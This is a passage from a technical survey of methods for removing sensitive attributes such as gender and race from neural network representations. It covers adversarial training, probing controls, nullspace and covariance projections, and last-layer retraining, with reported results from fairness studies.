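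Balancing may still change what a model uses, even if a probe finds the sensitive attribute just as easily afterward. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compared models whose training sets included from 25 to 2,500 examples that broke the association, with 2,500 making the set fully balanced. A probe recovered the attribute about equally well from all of them, but the model trained on balanced data was substantially more accurate on its worst group.

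### Attributes a model had no need to learn

Unlabeled features can't explain every case either. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network to classify gender in 23,000 face images where gender and race were almost unrelated (an association of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1). A probe then identified race with 62.2% accuracy, against 42.5% for always guessing the largest group. In a second dataset, which covered 500 people, a probe on a gender classifier identified the individual 33.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing.

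They then trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race, so there was no association between race and gender for the network to learn. Probes could still sort faces of four races with 61% to 62% accuracy, practically the same as before. The networks were also small and lacked the usual pretraining on other images, so neither skewed task data nor a pretrained encoder can account for the racial information in the representation.

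Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning. They found that the early layers of a gender network and of a network trained on the sensitive attribute learn very similar features, and they suspect that some tasks can't be learned without features general enough to be useful for other tasks. But even an untrained network preserves much of the information in its input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), probes for parts of speech did about as well on random representations as on one layer of a trained language model. The gender network may therefore have passed on information about race from its input without having learned it.

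Balancing the training data can remove a model's incentive to encode gender, but ordinary training doesn't reward the model for discarding information about gender. Adversarial training is meant to add that reward.

### A new probe beats the training adversary

Elazar and Goldberg found that a new probe could still detect race after adversarial training with gradient reversal, even when the adversary no longer could. In the sentiment network, the adversary's accuracy on race soon dropped to around 50% and stayed there, and was 49.0% after 50 rounds of training. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

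The other pairs showed the same pattern. For the mention task, adversarial training lowered the probe's accuracy on race from 71.5% to 63.1%, on gender from 60.1% to 58.5% and on age from 59.4% to 57.3%. About five-sixths of the gender leakage remained, even though the adversary could do no better than guess.

The most likely reason is that the encoder changes at every step, so the adversary has to keep adapting. Suppose one number in h is higher for men. Once the adversary relies on it, the encoder can reverse its sign or move the information to another number, and the adversary will be wrong until it adapts. Its accuracy can stay near 50% even though h contains the information throughout. A new probe can find this information because h is frozen and the probe can be trained for as long as necessary.

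Elazar and Goldberg ruled out another explanation, that the encoder had learned to remove information about race only from the tweets it was trained on. Probes trained on 90% of those tweets and tested on the other 10% were still 8 to 14 points more accurate than the adversary. They also found that the tweets for which nearly every probe correctly predicted the author's race contained rarer words than the others. These words may have appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to remove what they reveal about race.

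They also tried to strengthen the adversary. They gave it up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, raised its weight λ, and used several adversaries with different random starting points. With k adversaries the encoder minimizes

E = L_y − λ × (L_z1 + ... + L_zk),

so it has to fool all of them at once. Five adversaries brought the probe down to 54.8% for race in the sentiment network and 54.1% for gender in the mention network. For age, the lowest score, 53.2%, came from a single adversary with five times the usual weight, at the price of three and a half points on the task. No setting was best everywhere, and none removed the attribute completely. With ten adversaries, the network couldn't learn its task at all.

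On the 80/20 sentiment data, removal was harder and cost more:

| Training on the 80/20 data | Sentiment accuracy | Probe for race |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 79.5 | 73.5 |
| One adversary | 76.8 | 60.6 |
| One larger adversary (500 to 8,000 units) | 70.5 to 74.8 | 63.8 to 69.4 |
| Two adversaries | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Five adversaries | 71.5 | 58.6 |

Some of the lost accuracy was never legitimate, because it came from using race to predict sentiment, and the two were correlated in these data. More surprisingly, larger adversaries left more race information behind than the small one did, which makes it hard to believe that a big enough adversary would eventually succeed. Adversary ensembles remain unreliable on newer problems too. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), they lowered a demographic probe's AUC on chest X-rays from 0.961 to between 0.521 and 0.771,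 depending on the settings.

Wang and colleagues had better results, though they judged them by the model's outputs rather than h. With an adversary on the last convolutional layer, amplification fell from 9.93 to 4.57 on COCO and from 20.47 to 6.63 on imSitu, while F1 fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points. Blacking out every person in the COCO pictures removed less bias and lowered F1 by five points. New classifiers could still predict gender from the debiased models' outputs 65% of the time on COCO and 63% on imSitu, but the labels alone would have given about 60% on COCO. Combining the adversary with balanced data lowered the COCO figure to 54.9%, but F1 was then only 39.0, mostly because the training set was smaller.

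Song and Shmatikov's experiments suggest that even a newly trained probe can miss much of the information about an attribute that remains in a representation. Adversarial training lowered their probe's accuracy on race from 62.2% to 53.3% and left the accuracy on gender almost unchanged. They then trained a second, ordinary network to recognize race, and learned a transformation that made the cleaned representations resemble that network's. A probe on the transformed representations reached 59.4%. The transformation uses only the cleaned representations, so it can't have added any information about the person, and most of the earlier drop in accuracy came from race being harder for the first probe to find.

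### Biological age predictors in 2026

The problem has persisted since the small networks of 2018. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to estimate the age of mice from gene activity. They wanted it to work across laboratories, so they used an adversary to remove four attributes: sex, tissue, sequencing platform and the study that each sample came from. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two updates of the encoder.

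Paul and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the finished representations, and it recovered a considerable amount of information about the attributes, even though the adversary's predictions had become less correlated with the true attributes during training. The regression's accuracy tended to fall as they gave the adversary more weight, but not steadily.

They suggest that the adversary may have been too limited, or that some attributes are correlated with age, so the encoder can't discard them without hurting its predictions. The second suggestion is plausible, since tissues and studies may well differ in the ages they cover. The first is less convincing because logistic regression still detected the attributes, and it is a linear method, much simpler than the multilayer adversary that the encoder had already fooled. Another explanation fits the evidence better, which is that the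 adversary couldn't keep up with an encoder that kept changing during training.

Partial removal may still have helped. With the adversary, the average error in predicted age varied less between held-out studies, though the benefit was uneven. An adversary that was too strong made errors differ more between tissues, apparently because it removed real signs of age.

### Do the probes work on other people?

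Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned the earlier findings in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They pointed out that a probe will pick up any pattern that separates the groups in its data, including patterns that occur only by chance in that sample. They trained gender and age probes on the mention network as before, then tested them on text by other authors and on other kinds of text. The table gives the probes' accuracies in percent for encoders trained without and with an adversary.

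| Test set | Gender, without | Gender, with | Age, without | Age, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, other authors | 56.8 | 53.7 | 67.9 | 53.5 |
| Tweets by 100 new authors | 50.9 | 52.6 | | |
| Another set of tweets | 51.6 | 50.7 | | |
| Blogs | 50.9 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 55.1 |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4 | 49.3 | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.3 | 50.2 |

On data from outside the original collection, nearly every score is close to chance, even for the encoders trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues also showed 28 volunteers the tweets whose writers' gender the probes had identified most confidently. The volunteers couldn't reliably tell which ones men had written. The team concluded that the leakage was specific to the sample and would not bias the model's decisions about new people.

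The first row fits that conclusion less well. None of those authors appeared in the training data, yet the probes still beat chance by a statistically significant margin. This is weak evidence against it, because the test set had 10,000 tweets and the collection has up to 1,000 per author, so a few dozen unusual people could have shifted the result.

A representation may also still contain gender information even if a probe fails to transfer. Barrett and colleagues did not train new probes on the blogs or the reviews. Their test is reasonable for biased decisions, because a deployed model's last layer is fixed, like a transferred probe. It is less reassuring about privacy, since someone who obtained representations of blog posts could train a new probe on labeled blogs.

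They did not retest race, which had leaked most. Dialect is part of the wording, so it seems more likely to carry over to new authors than whatever had marked gender and age in this collection. They also did not dispute the finding about adversaries, and they say their results leave open how well adversarial training works. The reply therefore weakens the evidence that a mention detector encodes gender and age in general, but not the warning against trusting the adversary's score.

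### Rules for a sound probe test

Barrett and colleagues' main lesson is that probes should be tested on new people and, where possible, new sources of data. A random split of photographs or tweets can put the same person in both the training and test sets, and the probe may then recognize individuals and recall their gender.

A control task can reveal that kind of memorization. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* introduced the idea for language: each word gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and a probe learns to predict it. No representation could have encoded these labels, so any success is the probe's own doing. The probe's selectivity is

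selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the control task.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that when selectivity is low, high accuracy on the real property no longer shows that the representation encodes it. For a face dataset with several photographs of each person, the equivalent control would be to give each person a random label. Barrett and colleagues, like Paul and colleagues, ran a simpler control: they shuffled the attribute labels to see how well a probe does when there is nothing to find. An untrained encoder is another useful baseline because it separates what training added from what was already easy to read in the input.

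These controls guard against overestimating leakage, but a probe can also underestimate it, so Wang and colleagues regard any measured leakage as a lower bound. Trying several kinds of probe helps. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a newer removal method on the dialect tweets and the mention task. A four-layer neural network recovered race with 52.9% accuracy, which is close to guessing. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which looks up the most similar training examples, reached 57.3% on the same representations.

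Researchers must also probe the representation that people will use or share. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B to summarize hospital stays, using gradient reversal to hide the patient's recorded race. They kept each patient's records on one side of the train-test split and probed with equal numbers from five racial groups, so guessing would score 20%. Linear and nonlinear probes scored 20.3% and 20.6% on the last input word's vector, which the adversary had targeted. They scored between 27% and 33% on the average of all the words' vectors, an average that systems often store for search.

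The scores also depend on how long the model was trained. Liu and colleagues got the near-chance scores on the last word from a version saved after 1,200 training steps, which they chose using separate validation data. After 2,000 steps, the nonlinear probe's score had risen back to 22.8%, compared with 21.9% for a model trained for just as long without gradient reversal.

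## 2020 to 2022: projecting the attribute out of a finished model

Adversarial training is unreliable, and it has to be applied while the encoder is being trained. From 2020, researchers put more work into post-hoc methods, which leave a trained encoder unchanged and modify the representations it produces. With these methods, an engineer who has a finished age model can remove gender from h and retrain only the last layer. The idea came from research on word vectors.

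### One direction for gender

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that in vectors trained on Google News, "man" minus "woman" also roughly equals "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

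They tried to capture gender as a single direction. One pair of words is an unreliable guide because words have several uses ("man" can be an exclamation), so they took the differences for ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", and computed the direction that best accounts for all ten. If g is a vector of length 1 in that direction, they removed gender from a word that should be neutral, such as "receptionist", by

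h ← h − (h · g) g,

and then rescaled h to length 1. The dot product h · g multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so it measures how far the word leans toward one gender. Pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" stay distinct, but the method moves them so that every neutral word is equally close to both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that gender contributed to similarities between gender-neutral words. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender.

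Gonen and Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that most of this indirect information survives the removal. They took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly toward one gender, trained a classifier on 1,000 of the altered vectors and tested it on the other 4,000. It recovered the original leaning with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before the removal. A clustering algorithm, given no gender labels, divided the 1,000 most gendered words into their original two groups with 92.5% accuracy. "Nurse" no longer leaned toward "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". With a second method, which concentrates gender in one number during training so that users can drop it, the classifier's accuracy was higher, at 96.5%.

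### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used probes to find the directions instead of choosing word pairs by hand. For an age model, their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute h for every training face.
2. Train a linear probe, with weights w, to predict gender from h.
3. Remove the part of every h that lies along w: h ← h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w.
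4. Train a new probe on the changed representations, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until no probe does better than guessing.
5. Combine all the removals into one matrix P, replace h by Ph, and retrain the last layer to predict age.

Step 3 projects h onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weighted sum is zero. Suppose h has only two numbers and w is (0.6, 0.8). A man's face at (2, 1) has a weighted sum of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) moves it to (0.8, −0.6), where the sum is zero. A woman's face at (−2, 0.25) has a sum of −1 and moves to (−1.4, 1.05), where the sum is also zero. Every face lands on the line that is the probe's boundary between men and women, so the probe can no longer separate men from women.

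Each face's representation moves the shortest possible distance to reach that line, which limits how much it is distorted. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the distance between two representations changes by no more than the difference between their positions along w, so two faces that the probe scored as equally male stay exactly as far apart as before.

The goal is linear guardedness, meaning no linear classifier can predict the attribute from h better than a constant guess. The last layer is linear, so it can't use the attribute either.

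### Training each probe within one class

Repeating the projection can destroy information about the task. Suppose an encoder represents each of the thousand faces with one number for wrinkles and one for gender. The first probe relies on the gender number, and the first round removes it. But 65% of the men and 35% of the women have wrinkles, so a second probe can reach 65% accuracy from the wrinkle number alone. The second round then removes that number too, leaving nothing to predict age from.

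In their fairness experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues avoided this by training the probe in each round only on examples from one randomly chosen task class. Old men and old women are equally likely to have wrinkles, so after the first round a probe trained on old people can't do better than always guessing the same gender, and the information about wrinkles stays in the representation.

They introduced the variant to address the opposite problem, that a set of biographies may be guarded for gender as a whole while a probe can still detect gender among the nurses. This conditional leakage matters for the TPR gap, which compares men and women within a class.

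### Results on word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. They took the 7,500 words that leaned most toward "he", the 7,500 that leaned most toward "she", and 7,500 neutral words. At first, a linear classifier told the "he" and "she" words apart with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than guessing.

Ten rounds of INLP, which uses probes to choose the directions it removes, lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing the differences between ten hand-picked word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%.

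However, a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the finished vectors with 85.0% accuracy. A linear removal can't prevent this. For example, if two of the numbers in h have the same sign for men and opposite signs for women, no weighted sum of them separates the two groups, but a small network can learn to compare the signs. Another nonlinear classifier, of the type that Gonen and Goldberg had used, scored no better than chance, so testing with that type alone would have made the removal look complete.

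### Results on imbalanced tweets

Ravfogel and colleagues ran a controlled test on the dialect tweets that Elazar and Goldberg had used, with DeepMoji as the encoder. They kept sentiment and racial group each evenly balanced and varied only the association between them. The table gives accuracy in percent and the TPR gap in percentage points, before and after INLP.

| Beta | Sentiment accuracy | TPR gap |
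|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 → 75 | 19 → 16 |
| 0.2 | 78 → 74 | 29 → 22 |
| 0.4 | 81 → 66 | 38 → 24 |
| 0.6 | 84 → 67 | 45 → 15 |

The first row is more evidence that balanced data are not enough, since the classifier had a 19-point gap even with no association. The gap grew with the association, and INLP reduced it in every case.

The loss of accuracy is harder to judge. Accuracy before removal rose with the association, which suggests that the test tweets had the same skew as the training tweets and that the classifier gained by using race. Removal is meant to eliminate that gain. But the classifier scored 76% when race was no help, so a fall to 66% or 67% means INLP probably removed real information about sentiment too.

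Running fewer rounds would have avoided some of that accuracy loss. In the most skewed setting, accuracy barely fell during the first 180 rounds, while the TPR gap shrank considerably. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their number of rounds was somewhat arbitrary, and suggest that engineers adjust the number to choose how much accuracy to give up.

### Results on biographies

Bias in Bios, a set of biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, became the standard realistic test. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. That first sentence supplies the occupation label, and the classifier receives only the rest of the biography. The biographies are usually in the third person, so their pronouns supply the gender label. The occupations range in size from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers.

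Ravfogel and colleagues could still obtain 393,423 of the biographies. They represented each one in three ways: by the words it contains, by the sum of its FastText word vectors, and by a vector from the language model BERT. To summarize the TPR gaps of all 28 occupations in one number, they took the square root of the average squared gap, so that gaps favoring men and gaps favoring women don't cancel out.

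| Representation | Rounds of INLP | Accuracy (%) | TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 | 78.2 → 80.1 | 20.3 → 12.4 |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1 → 73.0 | 18.4 → 8.9 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9 → 75.2 | 18.4 → 9.5 |

INLP roughly halved the gap for FastText and BERT but lowered accuracy by five to six points. It also weakened classifiers' tendency to recognize women better in occupations with more women. With FastText, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its TPR gap fell from 0.90 to 0.43. Deleting names and pronouns from the text had only lowered the correlation to 0.71 in De-Arteaga and colleagues' experiments with word vectors.

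### Why INLP removes more than it needs to

Three papers in 2022 argued that much of the damage INLP does to a representation is unnecessary because the method removes the wrong directions. The direction that best predicts gender is often different from the one along which men and women differ on average.

Suppose the first number in h is z plus the brightness of the photograph, and the second is the brightness alone, which is unrelated to gender. The best probe, with weights (1, −1), subtracts the second number from the first and recovers z exactly. Projecting onto its nullspace replaces both numbers with their average, which is brightness plus z/2. This average is still higher for men, so INLP needs a second round, which removes everything left, including the brightness. Removing only the first number would have eliminated gender and kept the brightness, because men and women differ on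 average only in that number.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, turned this into a method, mean projection. It uses the same formula as step 3 of INLP, but with

w = (average h of the men) − (average h of the women),

and for a two-valued attribute it takes one step. On GloVe, a single mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to 50.6%, and INLP needed 14 rounds to get there. It also disturbed the vectors less. Of the 120 nearest neighbors of 40 random words, mean projection changed 8 and INLP changed 43.

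After INLP, the similarities between word vectors matched human judgments of similarity better (the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.49), and Ravfogel and colleagues suspected that gender had been distorting the similarities. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that mean projection alone produced almost no improvement, but that following it with 34 projections along random directions raised the correlation to 0.48 on average. The improvement therefore seems to come from having fewer dimensions and to have little to do with gender.

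The weakness of mean projection is that a few extreme examples can pull a group's average away from most of the group. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proved that a version using a kind of median has close to the best possible worst-case performance, but this version takes too long to compute for vectors with hundreds of numbers.

### A contest between a probe and a projection

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looked for the best projection directly. They set up a contest,

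min over θ, max over P, of the sum of L_z(z, θ · Ph),

in which θ stands for the weights of a linear probe and P for a projection that removes a fixed number of directions. The probe tries to reduce its loss L_z, and the projection tries to increase it. This is adversarial training with a frozen encoder, where the only thing that can change besides the probe is P.

If the probe is a linear regression, the exact solution to the contest is to project out the direction of the covariance between the representation h and the attribute z. For a two-valued attribute, mean projection removes the same direction. INLP starts by removing the direction of the best regression weights, which is generally different, and the paper proves that INLP can therefore remove more directions than necessary.

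For classifiers such as logistic regression there is no such formula, and searching for P is difficult because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The method, R-LACE, therefore allows P to be any weighted average of projections during training and converts it into a true projection at the end. Because training doesn't converge smoothly, the researchers repeatedly froze P and trained a new probe until it stopped improving. They ended the search once the new probe did no better than guessing.

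On GloVe, removing one direction with R-LACE brought a linear classifier's accuracy close to 50%, while INLP had not reached that level after removing 20. R-LACE was also tested on the raw pixels of small grayscale CelebA photographs. Removing one direction brought linear classifiers for glasses, smiles, beards and baldness to within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. The projection for glasses did this by adding something like sunglasses to every face.

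### Removing the covariance

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, arrived at a similar solution with spectral attribute removal (SAL). They compute the covariance between each number in h and the attribute,

Ω = (1/n) × (sum of h zᵀ),

where n is the number of examples and z can be a list of numbers, such as one for each group. A standard matrix decomposition then ranks the directions in h by how strongly they vary with z, and SAL removes the first k.

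On GloVe, removing one direction did not change a linear classifier's accuracy, but removing two lowered it to 50.2%. This seems to contradict the finding that removing one is enough. The most likely explanation is that Shao and colleagues did not first subtract the overall average from the vectors. The top direction could then capture what male and female words have in common, and the second could capture how they differ.

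SAL needs no repeated training. On the BERT biographies, it computed the projection in 0.35 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for INLP. Shao and colleagues also repeated the tweet experiment with a test set balanced for both race and sentiment, so using race could not improve the score.

| Beta | Accuracy: no removal | INLP | SAL, k = 2 | TPR gap: no removal | INLP | SAL, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
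| 0 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 22 | 19 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 31 | 26 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 72 | 52 | 72 | 40 | 1 | 18 |

INLP's gap in the last row is only one point because the classifier was close to guessing, with 52% accuracy, and guessing treats both groups alike. SAL more than halved the gap without losing any accuracy.

SAL also worked with few labels, which is useful because people often don't want to disclose their race or gender, and privacy rules may forbid asking. When only 5,000 of 100,000 tweets had a race label, the sentiment classifier's accuracy was 71% to 76% after SAL, compared with 57% to 59% after INLP.

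### How many directions, and at what cost

All four methods have results for BERT representations of the biographies. The experiment differed from paper to paper, so it is fairest to compare rows from the same paper.

| Paper | Method | Directions removed | Occupation accuracy (%) | TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues, 2022 | R-LACE | 1 | 79.1 → 78.9 | 14.5 → 10.9 |
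| | R-LACE | 100 | 79.1 → 77.3 | 14.5 → 10.2 |
| | INLP | 100 | 79.1 → 71.9 | 14.5 → 9.9 |
| Shao and colleagues | SAL | 2 | 80 → 78 | 21 → 9 |
| | INLP | up to 300 | 80 → 69 | 21 → 6 |
| Haghighatkhah and colleagues | Mean projection | up to 28 | 74.7 → 75.2 | 15.3 → 8.7 |
| | INLP | up to 300 | 74.7 → 74.7 | 15.3 → 6.5 |

Mean projection needed more than one direction here because Haghighatkhah and colleagues equalized the averages of men and women separately in each of the 28 occupations. Their starting accuracy with BERT, 74.7%, looks too low, since the other papers measured 79% to 81%, so their BERT results are not good evidence that either method preserves accuracy. Their FastText results are easier to interpret. Accuracy fell from 77.9% to 75.6% with mean projection and to 73.6% with INLP, and the gap shrank slightly more with mean projection.

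Removing fewer directions preserves more accuracy. INLP usually achieved the smallest TPR gap, but its accuracy fell by 7 to 11 points in two of the three papers. When a classifier correctly identifies fewer people, the largest possible gap also shrinks. R-LACE lost much less accuracy than INLP even when both removed 100 directions, so accuracy also depends on which directions are removed.

The loss in accuracy also depends on the encoder. When the R-LACE team first trained BERT itself to recognize occupations, accuracy was 85.1%, and it stayed between 85.0% and 85.1% whether they removed one direction or 100, with either method. An encoder trained for the task probably represents occupation so strongly that removing many directions from the last layer has little effect on accuracy.

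The benefit was small in that case too. A linear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 97% to about 54%, close to what it would score by always guessing the larger group, but the TPR gap shrank only from 12.3 points to between 11.3 and 11.7. The researchers concluded that the link between predictable gender and unequal error rates is not clear-cut. One reason may be that removing gender from the biographies as a whole does not guarantee that it is removed within each occupation.

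Adversarial training did worse in the same experiment. Training BERT with gradient reversal reduced the adversary's accuracy almost to chance, but new probes still identified gender with more than 99% accuracy, and the TPR gap was no smaller than after ordinary training.

A model's original last layer often works badly on projected representations, so it needs retraining. When retraining is impossible, Shao and colleagues suggest removing the attribute only partially, by replacing the representation h with λPh + (1 − λ)h, where P is the projection and λ is between 0 and 1. This preserves more of the original layer's accuracy, but anyone who knows P and λ can usually reverse the removal.

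None of the four methods protects against nonlinear probes. Small neural networks still identified the gender of GloVe words with 82% accuracy after mean projection and more than 90% after R-LACE, and nonlinear classifiers could still predict it after SAL removed 30 directions. This remaining information may be acceptable inside an age model whose last layer is linear, but not in representations that a hospital shares with others. LEACE (2023) then gave an exact formula for linear removal, while *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) addressed information that linear probes miss.

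## 2020 to 2026: keeping the encoder and retraining the last layer on balanced data

Projection removes gender from h so that the last layer can't use it. Another option is to leave h unchanged and retrain the last layer until it gives gender no weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) supported this approach in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They argued that a network trained on skewed data usually learns the real features as well as the spurious ones, and that the main problem is that the last layer gives the spurious ones too much weight.

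The earlier encoder represents each of the thousand faces with one number for wrinkles and one for gender. Retraining the last layer on balanced faces would lower the weight on gender from 1.39 to 0 and leave the weight on wrinkles at 1.10.

### Accuracy on the worst group

Researchers in this area mostly judge a model by its worst-group accuracy. A group here is a combination of task label and sensitive attribute, such as old women, and the measure is the model's accuracy on whichever group it handles worst:

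worst-group accuracy = min over y and z of P(prediction = y given y, z).

On the thousand faces, the classifier that uses only gender is 80% accurate on average, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it gets every old woman and every young man wrong. The wrinkle classifier scores 75% on both measures.

Waterbirds, one of the two image datasets usually used for testing, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell water birds from land birds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and the smallest group, water birds on land, has only 56 images. The background is convenient for experiments because it is easy to swap or remove, though it isn't a sensitive attribute.

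The other test uses the celebrity photographs of CelebA. The task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the sensitive attribute. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the counts for the training images:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

When one class is rare, beta can make gender look less informative than it is. About 24% of the women are blond and 2% of the men, so beta is −0.22, smaller in size than the 0.6 for the thousand faces. But men make up 48% of the people who aren't blond and under 6% of those who are, so seeing that a face is a man's multiplies the odds against blond hair by about 8. In the thousand faces, gender changes the odds of old age only by a factor of 4.

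### Why large networks memorize small groups

The obvious remedy is to give small groups more weight in training. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) multiplied each example's loss by 1/p, where p is its group's share of the training data. In the thousand faces, each old man would get a weight of 2.5 and each old woman a weight of 10, giving all four groups equal total weight.

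The method worked for small networks but not for large ones. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4% on new images. Networks large enough to label every training image correctly had a worst-group accuracy below 40%, even though their average accuracy was higher. They had apparently learned to label the blond men in the training set by memorizing individual pictures.

The number of examples a network has to memorize helps explain this. A network that follows the gender rule on the thousand faces gets 800 right and must memorize the other 200. With the wrinkle rule, it must memorize 250. If training favors the solution that needs less memorizing, the network will use gender, and giving the old women extra weight doesn't change how many faces each rule requires it to memorize.

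Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with many noise features, which it can use to memorize examples. When many solutions fit all the training data, training leads to the one with the smallest weights, regardless of how much each group counts in the loss. Each memorized example makes the weights larger. Relying on the associated feature therefore increases their size in proportion to the size of the small groups, while relying on a noisy true feature increases it in proportion to the size of the whole training set. The theorem assumes that at most one example in 2,001 breaks the association, but larger models also did worse on the small groups in simulations where one in ten did.

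Networks also tend to fit the small groups late, because they often learn the associated feature first. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, that feature continues to affect the output throughout training. In an age model, this would keep the loss on old women and young men high after the network had fitted most other faces, and a large network could then reduce that loss by memorizing their faces.

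### Discarding or reweighting examples

Subsampling, which discards examples until all groups are the same size, does change how many faces the model must memorize. With 100 faces left in each group, a model that uses the gender rule must memorize 200 of the 400 faces, while one that uses the wrinkle rule must memorize only 100.

For CelebA, this meant keeping only 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on those images still reached 84.9% accuracy on its worst group and 88.9% on average. The best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the images, had about the same average accuracy but reached only 74.4% on its worst group.

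Idrissi and colleagues compared simple balancing with more elaborate methods, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method. One of the more elaborate methods, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest losses. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Needs gender or background labels for training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
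|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 79.7 | 85.5 |
| Subsampling classes | No | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Reweighting classes | No | 82.9 | 86.1 |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 |

The last three methods perform about equally well, given that results vary by one to three points between runs. Subsampling is the easiest to use. It was about seven times faster than group DRO and worked without the early stopping and strong regularization that reweighting needs. Without them, results fell by an average of 12 points over four tests with group reweighting and by 1.5 points with group subsampling.

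However, discarding data is a poor choice when the association is weak. In a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, negation words indicated the answer in only a small share of the examples. Group DRO scored 78.0% on this test, while subsampling the groups scored 68.9%.

The first row's figure for ordinary training on CelebA is higher than the 46.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues report. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings for every method, including ordinary training, by worst-group accuracy on validation images with gender labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, ordinary training lost 15.6 points over the four tests and subsampling groups lost 10.4. Much of the improvement that papers credit to a method may therefore come from using group labels to select the model.

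### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues put the group labels to more direct use. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train the whole network on the skewed data in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the last layer.
3. Take images that the network has not seen, and subsample them until all groups are the same size.
4. Train a new last layer on their representations, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. Repeat this with ten random subsamples and average the weights.

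Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds. Group DRO, which needs group labels for the entire training set, scored 88.9% and 91.4%. Average accuracy fell by four points on both datasets. Some loss is expected because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where gender and background help predict the label.

The gains are possible only if the encoder has learned the real features. To check this, the researchers trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched its bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, almost as high as for a network trained on balanced data. In a related experiment, the score for a picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, just as wrinkles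 and gender add up in the two-number example.

The new layer should be trained on images that the encoder has not seen. Training it on balanced subsets of the original training images gave a worst-group accuracy of only 80.7% on CelebA, probably because the encoder had partly memorized those images. Retraining the entire network on the small balanced set did worse, with 77.8% on CelebA and 35.6% on Waterbirds, because the set was large enough to fit a last layer but too small to train an encoder.

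### Separate last layers for men and women

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, had earlier tried giving one encoder two last layers, one for men and one for women. (They are a different team from the one that measured leakage in balanced photographs.) Of the two layers, each training face updates only the one for its gender. For a new face, the model adds the scores from both layers, so it doesn't need a gender label.

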